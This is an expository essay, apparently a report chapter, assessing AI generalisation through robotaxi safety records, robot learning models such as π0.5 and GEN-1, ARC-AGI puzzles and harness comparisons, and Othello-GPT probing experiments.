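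The comparison with human learning only partly holds. People do learn from odd situations, but Hogan behaved safely in this one without having seen it before. Waymo's cars had hundreds of millions of miles of experience, more than a person could collect in many lifetimes, and one of them still failed in this situation. On this point the sceptics of 2018 have a good case. Fixing each failure with its own update or restriction can make a fleet very safe, but it is weak evidence of a general understanding of traffic.

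Some crashes are not failures of understanding. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. If that is correct, few human drivers would have done better.

### Do the cars cope with new cities?

Waymo and Tesla both expanded quickly in 2026. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing it to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In November, Potter put the total at 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Tesla had driverless cars in eight cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Its cars in the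 San Francisco Bay Area still had human supervisors, as California's rules required. Some of Tesla's cars in Austin and Dallas were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

Atlanta is the best evidence that Waymo's skill carries over to a new place. Waymo's cars had driven only 8.6 million rider-only miles there by June 2026, compared with 92 million in Phoenix. They had about 7 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance. That is a reduction of 87%, larger than in Phoenix. The cars succeeded under distribution shift, but the shift was moderate because Waymo had prepared and tested them for the city before carrying passengers.

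The safety figures cover only five of the 15 areas, and none of the five gets much snow. Snow hides lane markings, changes the shapes that lidar measures and lengthens braking distances. Denver, where the service opened to the public in September, gets plenty of snow, so the winter of 2026–27 should be a harder test.

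## Robots in homes and factories they have not seen

Unlike a self-driving car, which has to avoid contact, a robot that tidies a kitchen has to touch almost everything, and each object weighs, bends or slips differently. Most factory robots avoid this difficulty by repeating set movements on parts that always arrive in the same place. Elsewhere, a robot may face a new room with the cupboards in different places, a new object such as a mug with an odd handle, or a new task that nobody has demonstrated to it. A robot can cope with one of these and fail at another, so a success rate means little unless we know what was new in the test.

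### From camera images to movements

In 2022 Google researchers built SayCan, which used a language model to plan for a robot. It could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and going to the spill, but separate software had to produce the movements. Producing them turned out to be harder than planning, as Williams recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026). A year later Google researchers made RT-2 by taking a language model that could also process pictures and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a camera image and an instruction, RT-2 produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. It was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its largest version produced only one to three commands a second.

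Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a later VLA in detail. They work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and their robots have two arms on a wheeled base and four cameras. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then computes movements for that subtask:

p(movement, subtask | images, instruction) = p(subtask | images, instruction) × p(movement | images, subtask)

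Here "images" also includes the current positions of the robot's joints. One network does both jobs. It sends target positions to the arms 50 times a second. No other software plans a path or checks for collisions, so there is much less engineering around the network than in a Waymo car.

In the first stage of training, software converts recorded movements into tokens, and the network learns to predict the next token, as a language model does. Some roboticists doubt that predicting movements is so much like predicting words. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University said that grasping a coffee mug involves geometry, motion and contact, and is much more complex than predicting a word.

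The second stage makes the movements smoother and faster to compute. The software mixes a recorded movement a with random numbers ω:

x = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the difference between the movement and the random numbers. In use it starts from random numbers alone and turns them into a movement in ten steps. The random start helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the demonstrators passed a glass on the left and half on the right, a network that had learned the average would knock it over.

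### Where the examples come from

The web contains hardly any recorded robot movements, so companies have to make their own. The most direct way is to have a person steer a robot remotely through a task while a computer records everything, but this is slow and expensive. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of such recordings from its mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and they made up only 2.4% of the examples in π0.5's first training stage. The rest came from other robots, including arms fixed to tables, and from captioned pictures and other web data. Later the company added examples in which people talked a robot through a job step by step.

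Other companies record people instead. Generalist, a start-up, gives workers wearable pincers that capture small movements and video as they work, as *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes. The company had over half a million hours of recordings by April 2026, about as long as a person is awake in a lifetime. Figure and Tesla, which build humanoid robots, rely on ordinary video of people's hands. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts. Video is cheap, but it doesn't show how hard the hand is pressing. (Meta's V-JEPA 2 uses video in another way, by learning to predict it.)

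Simulation costs even less, and a simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. This has worked well for walking, where controllers trained in simulation can run real robots. But a wet plate or a crumpled shirt is much harder to simulate accurately.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. Black and colleagues report consistent success in every home. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%.

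To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes that were in none of the training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. Every version trained on the same number of distinct examples, so the improvement came from variety rather than quantity, as it had with CLIP. The researchers also trained a comparison model on recordings from the test homes themselves, and the 104-location version did about as well on these tasks.

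A model trained only on the home recordings from the 104 locations did much worse than the full model, and so did one trained only on recordings from the test homes. Much of the robot's skill in a new kitchen came from data from other robots doing other tasks.

New objects were harder for the robot than new rooms. Its success at picking up a named object rose with the number of training locations, but it rose more slowly for types of object that were missing from the robot recordings. Leaving out the web data made performance on those unfamiliar types significantly worse. The web has pictures of nearly everything people keep in kitchens, so the network had probably been trained on pictures of objects the robot had never handled.

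These experiments provide little evidence about new tasks, because the test tasks resembled the training tasks. The homes had messy layouts and contents, but each instruction specified the job, and the robot never had to judge whether a half-full glass was rubbish. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles. Sometimes its arm blocked its view of the spill it was wiping, or it opened and closed the same drawer several times.

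### Scaling laws for robot data

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran real robots more than 15,000 times. A robot's performance in new settings followed roughly a power law in the number of environments and objects it had trained on. Four people then spent one afternoon collecting data for two tasks, and robots trained on that data succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

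That is remarkably little effort, and it shows that enough robot data can be collected for a single short task. But each network in the study could do only one task, and a robot in a home would need to do hundreds, often in combination. Black and colleagues consider it infeasible to prepare a robot for a job such as cleaning a kitchen just by collecting more robot recordings.

Generalist disagrees in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which reports on models trained on 270,000 hours of recordings. As the number of recorded movement sequences grew, the models' error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law, much as a language model's loss does. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Piekniewski had argued that more computing power helps little without more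 data, but here the size of the network also limited improvement.

A model with a low prediction error on recordings can still fail when it controls a robot. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from where the demonstrators' hands were, the next camera image differs slightly from any in the training data, which makes the next movement a little worse, and the drift can grow. Generalist therefore also compared real robots in blind trials, and those whose models had trained on more data succeeded more often.

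In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, trained on the larger collection and then on about one hour of robot data for each task:

| Task | No prior training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds. Its predecessor took about 34 seconds, as did π*0.6 on a comparable box. Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6, a successor to π0.5, partly by reinforcement learning. GEN-1's speedup can't be attributed to scaling alone, because Generalist also improved its algorithms and added reinforcement learning.

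These workstations were far tidier than a kitchen, and the same few objects arrived repeatedly. Generalist chose which tasks to show, and it says not every task it tried reached 99%. When a washer slipped in the gripper, the robot could put it down and grasp it again or use its other hand. Generalist describes such recoveries as well outside the training distribution. That is hard to check, since half a million hours of people handling things probably include many slips.

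### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind tried a similar task on production lines in working car factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest VLA on 10 November, and *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes the trial. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job. The success rate was 96%.

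The brackets lay loose in the bins, so the robot had to find a grip each time, which a machine that repeats set movements can't do. Otherwise the setting was orderly, with known parts and containers and an unambiguous result. The task was also not new to the model. Apptronik's chief executive said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). That small drop is the trial's best evidence of generalisation.

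Google DeepMind called this a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's speed. If the robot picked one bracket every 30 seconds and failed on 4% of them, someone would have to correct about 38 mistakes in an eight-hour shift.

The company also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, compared with 0% on both for an earlier model. These increases may reflect gradual improvement rather than new abilities, because the tasks were scored pass or fail, as GPT-3's arithmetic was.

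### Tasks that nobody demonstrated

A general language model can attempt a task without demonstrations, because it has already learned from text what a dishwasher is for and can write code that moves a robot. In 2025, when Black and colleagues let GPT-4 choose the subtasks for π0.5, the robot did worse than with any other method they compared. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra was choosing exact gripper positions itself, and Williams reports that it briefly led the robot benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5.

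Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this ability on ten household and industrial tasks. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then ten scored episodes. The scored episodes had different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details from the practice ones, such as a different melody to play on a toy piano.

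The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in every episode of four tasks: playing the piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking the robot to its goal, which every other model also did every time. These tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

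This is the clearest test of new tasks in new rooms, but it was less messy than a home because the simulator could detect exactly whether a dish was in the rack, and dropping one only lowered the score. The models failed at the two tasks closest to ordinary housework, where the robot has to keep hold of a plate or gather up soft cloth.

Tests on real robots also showed fast progress from a low base. The company XDOF had language models control two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

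Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index, in which a lead of d points means

odds of scoring higher on the same test = 10^(d/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra leads π0, the best system of October 2024, by about 800 points, or odds of 100 to 1. Its leading rivals from August trailed it by a factor of more than nine. But the index measures only which system does better, and both can do badly. On the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, the top language model finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach nine in ten if the pace of improvement since September lasts another year, but this extrapolates from only three months of data.

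General progress in language models may not fully explain such a fast change. Across 21 models, Playground found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, which is what one would expect if the skill came with general ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points above what its coding scores predicted, a factor of nine in the odds. Playground believes that companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, part of the gain came from training on a new kind of task rather than from abilities carried over from text.

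How a language model is connected to a robot also affects what it can do. Anthropic found in 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated contest among four models, in which the language models beat a specialised system at following instructions and judging spatial relationships, but lost to it at actions such as opening doors and pouring. In a test that required lifting a pot, the model recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly, and it succeeded once the instructions mentioned the handles. When the organisers removed the record of earlier steps, GPT-6 Astra picked up blocks but kept repeating a failed attempt to put them in a box.

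Speed is another obstacle in a messy setting. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds before each movement, too long to catch a sliding plate, and was too large to run on the robot itself. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that engineers will overcome these delays. They could also divide the work between a large model that decides what to do and a small, fast one that moves the arms, much as Google DeepMind did at Mercedes-Benz.

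### What robot makers regard as the bottleneck

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that the biggest bottleneck was that robots did not generalise well enough, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). A manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, although Unitree is also developing models meant to fix it. Physical Intelligence called generalising to the open world one of the field's biggest unsolved problems and wrote that solving it would take more than scale. Generalist, by contrast, said when it introduced its GEN-0 model that data no longer limited robotics.

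The companies may have different jobs in mind. Generalist sells robots' work to factories and warehouses, where collecting an hour of data for each task is little trouble. The owner of a household robot can't be expected to provide an hour of demonstrations for every new kind of jar.

### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were collecting the wrong data. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and now builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment. He accepts that learning from raw examples transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he thinks it worked because engineers had already found good ways to capture and prepare the signal. Speech recognition, for example, used methods from telephone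 engineers, who had worked out which parts of the sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, after the researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots trained on video of moving hands will not become dexterous, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

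The history only partly supports him. Convolution, his example of a structure that engineers built into image networks, turned out to be unnecessary, and the best version of CLIP didn't use it. The match experiment also supports a weaker conclusion than his, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with all her senses, so the videos don't show how well someone could learn it by sight alone.

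Benjie Holson, a colleague whose work Brooks had cited, gave a more damaging reply. He had listed what robots lack when they learn from remote operation, including touch, force at the wrist and precision better than one to three centimetres, and had proposed fifteen household challenges that he thought would expose these gaps. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what is possible with vision and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots could insert a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors, and they needed only more demonstrations to learn how. A camera can often show contact indirectly, for instance when the bread bends under the knife.

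However, Brooks was writing mainly about robots with human-like hands, and those robots still get uneven results. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports on a humanoid with multi-fingered hands running the model that preceded Gemini Robotics 2.5. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag and only 36% of attempts to screw a bulb in. A person screwing in a bulb can feel the thread catch, which is hard to detect with a camera. The low success rate on that task fits Brooks's argument, though it doesn't prove that the robot failed for lack of touch.

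If simple grippers with cameras can do most household jobs, the lack of touch matters less than Brooks thinks, but the case for giving robots human hands is also weaker. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years, though he doubts that they will look like people. His forecast about profit has not been settled. The Mercedes-Benz trial does not refute it, because nobody has published what the robot cost to run or whether it saved money.

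## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games with unstated rules

A robot can fail at housework because it misunderstands the job or because it grips badly, and its success rate doesn't show which. The ARC-AGI tests avoid this problem because they require no physical skill. They consist of puzzles and simple video games whose rules the player has to work out. François Chollet, who created Keras, designed the first version to expose what he thought scaled-up networks lacked.

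In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with training data or build it in by hand. A chess program that has played itself millions of times may be unable to play draughts. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In much simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

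Priors are what a system knows before it starts, experience is how much practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from that practice. If one player becomes good at a new card game after five hands and another needs five million to become equally good, the first is more intelligent.

Chollet expected deep learning to do badly on a test built on this idea. If each task has its own rule and comes with only a few examples, a network has little data to fit, and training it on more web pages or photographs won't supply the rule. He thought a program that searched for short explanations of the examples would do better. But as with Marcus's argument about interpolation, nobody could be sure in advance that a network trained on enough text wouldn't learn a general way of finding rules.

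### A puzzle, a game and a score

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, followed by an input whose output the solver must supply. In one public puzzle, which has green squares on a black background, the rule that fits every pair is that yellow fills any area the green closes off. The smallest pair also fits a narrower rule, that a black square turns yellow when it has green neighbours on all four sides. A larger pair rules this out, because whole blocks of black turn yellow, including squares with black neighbours. In the same pair, the space inside a broken green outline stays black. The solver must apply the rule to the last grid without getting a single square wrong.

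ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with a game. At each turn, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, the current level and a list of permitted actions, such as direction keys, clicks or undo (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). In the game FT09, the grid shows coloured tiles, a few of which carry a small pattern. A player might start by clicking a plain tile and see its colour change, but must still work out the goal. Each patterned tile is a clue to which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player learns that this guess was right only when all the clues are satisfied and the level ends. Later levels combine the rules into harder puzzles.

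The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for one level:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here, a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first level of a three-level game, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the second and never finishes the third. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 25%. The extra credit for beating the baseline can make up for slow levels but not for unfinished ones.

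ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, set the baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

*Memento 3* (2026) notes that, under this rule, an agent can build a model of the game and rehearse moves in that model without adding to its count. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game an agent needs, as Chollet intended, but not how much computing power it uses.

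### From near zero to 100%, three times

At first, scaling alone barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), recalled that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, only 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. o3 had trained on the test's public puzzles, but ARC Prize measured these scores on 100 puzzles it had kept private. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had, and that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change.

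That concession was fair but partial. The success of o3 refuted the idea that deep learning as a whole could not handle such puzzles. It did not refute Chollet's view that simply enlarging GPT-3 would fail, because OpenAI made o3 by adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning to a language model.

ARC Prize then released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. o3 scored 3% on it. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limits hardware and cost, reached 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

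Scores fell again with the games of ARC-AGI-3. When they appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Two weeks after that, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

These collapses give sceptics some support, because each suggests that models had become good at one format without gaining much that carried over. Some models in the current table still show this gap. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 and 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. But the strongest models have recovered faster each time. It took five years for a model to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

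### What the two harnesses do

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, could hardly play a puzzle game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

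OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores use one standard setup so that companies' models can be compared fairly.

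By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. Under its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for the 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's own table. That table doesn't name the harness but evidently lists adapter scores for the leading models.

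| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Even the models' ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it slightly with an adapter.

News reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch often compare its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models were run on different harnesses. TNW acknowledges making this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and compares the models on the same harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The article adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort.

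TNW's headline is still an exaggeration. The adapter gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, and contains no facts about the games, no search procedure and no code. This is more like letting a chess player remember the plan behind the last move than giving a self-driving car a map, which supplies knowledge the car would otherwise lack. With the same two settings, Sol scored 38.3% on public games that were probably easier for it than the private ones, since it also did better on them under the official harness. Most of the difference between 38% and 99.9% must be due to the model.

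Other harnesses contributed much more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that requires a model to write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the same public games where its official score was 13%. So in July Sol already had most of the ability it needed, but it relied on people to supply the method.

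That result should be discounted somewhat, because anyone can study the public games, and because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun each game with a score below 80, then kept the better score. With a similar system, described in *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 public levels and scored 99.9. But in 22 of the 25 games the scored attempt followed unscored sessions, whereas the human baseline comes from first-time players. One contestant told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the official leaderboard.

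### The offline contest

Entries in the annual ARC Prize contest run without internet access on modest hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. Nearly 8,500 teams took part in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a top entry that used an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The model would fill 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. To fit it on the contest machines, Frieder removed some of its component networks, stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter and then retrained the model to limit the damage.

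For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model worked separately. Each wrote a program to turn the inputs into the outputs, ran it on the examples and corrected it. Another copy then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. For the games, the model tried a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then recorded in a file the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and which scripts were worth reusing. It could consult the file when its earlier reasoning was no longer available to it. None of its parameters changed in response to the test games. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

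Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, which suggests that scaling alone doesn't explain it. The scores of much smaller systems in the contest also suggest this. A network with only 76 million parameters, slightly more than AlexNet, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2, and AlexNot, a program with no neural network, scored 13.3% on the public puzzles. But these small systems scored far below the entries that got over 85%, and Frieder's entry began with a large network that someone else had trained on a great deal of text.

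### Astra's shorthand, and who can claim it

GPT-6 Astra did without most of this machinery. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that the notes Astra kept while playing were unusually precise. In the game s5i5, which has arms that extend and turn on a hub, Astra used a notation nobody had given it to record a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In a different game it wrote down the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

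With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought that a machine might finish the games but would need much more exploration than a person. They now describe an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has grasped how a game works needs about as few actions as people do.

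Astra's best run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

When researchers also let Astra run code, it built its own tools. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for the guards' patrols, and one more to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize rightly treats the result as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the human players didn't even have a scratch pad.

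Marcus had argued since before 2018 that deep learning needed explicit symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product makes and manipulates symbolic world models, and he praises the system as a genuine advance. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, which nobody knew at the time. He expects the system to work best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

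A defender of deep learning can interpret the same notes as evidence in its favor. Marcus wanted engineers to add symbolic machinery to networks, but this trained network produced the symbols by itself. ARC Prize's two harnesses had no interpreter to execute the shorthand, so the network wrote it, read it and worked out what followed from it. The shorthand had a practical use, because under the Standard harness the private reasoning vanished after each move and the notes were the main way to carry a plan forward.

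Both readings can be right, because they are about different things. Marcus was right that explicit rules are very useful in an unfamiliar setting, and the success of the rule-writing harnesses supports his view. But the claim that people must build the symbolic part now looks weaker. It is a little generous to say Astra "invented" its notation, since it had presumably trained on a great deal of human writing and code, which are full of compact notation. Still, sceptics had doubted that training could produce a system that learns to use notation from examples and then devises a new one for a game nobody has described.

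The stronger objection is that Astra may have practised on similar games. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the model on games of this type, and a company could easily generate thousands of them. The private test games would still have new rules, so memorising answers would not help, but the general habits of play would be familiar. Chollet's definition counts all such practice as experience, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken within the game. A model can therefore score 100% after so much preparation that it would look inefficient by the definition behind the test. Human testers also bring a lifetime of practice, including other video games, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but it can't show whether the model or the human learns more efficiently.

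### A world that waits its turn

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and it acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike the real world. *Memento 3* writes this as an equation:

s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t)

In these games, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, with no chance involved. If a click turns a tile red once, it will do so whenever the situation is the same, so a single contrary observation is enough to discard a rule. The system in *Algebraic World Model* benefits from this. It recorded 742 concepts as code across the public games and withdrew 143 of them while revising its models. In a kitchen, by contrast, the same grip sometimes holds a wet plate and sometimes doesn't. It takes roughly 200 tries of each grip to tell one that works 90% of the time from one that works 80%.

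The games also stay still until the player acts, so a model can think for a minute or an hour about a single step, whereas a pan of milk can boil over while a cook is thinking. Actions always happen exactly as chosen, so the player doesn't have to judge force or aim. The player can see most of the relevant information, although the last level of one game hides everything outside the player's surroundings. The goal is unstated, but it exists, and the game signals when the player has reached it, whereas the owner of a kitchen may be unable to confirm that a task there has been done correctly.

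These omissions matter in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, yet in Artificial Analysis's simulated household tests it got no laundry into the washing machine. Those tests added continuous movement and a body, but not vague goals. Models have gained a real ability to discover rules, which those of early 2026 lacked, but it seems to be only one of the things a household robot needs.

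ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, will not fill these gaps. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. That would be a harder test of thought, but its tasks might be even tidier than the current ones.

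## Taxi routes, orbits and generated video: whether prediction yields a world model

A system can predict well without capturing what produces the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which put the Earth at the centre and still matched what people saw in the sky. But the model implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Networks that learn by prediction could have the same fault. To find out, researchers train small networks on data from a system whose structure they know, such as a board game or a street map, and check whether the networks have recovered that structure.

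### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. They did not give it the rules or the information that there was a board.

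On new games, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

They then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a second, much smaller network. The probe takes the numbers inside Othello-GPT partway through a game and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. At best, it got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the researchers probed an untrained copy.

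A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. So Li and colleagues changed the internal numbers during a game, using the same kind of downhill steps that training applies to parameters, until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Othello-GPT's predicted moves then fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach. This is the most convincing part of the experiment, because the network could not have remembered the right moves from a previous game.

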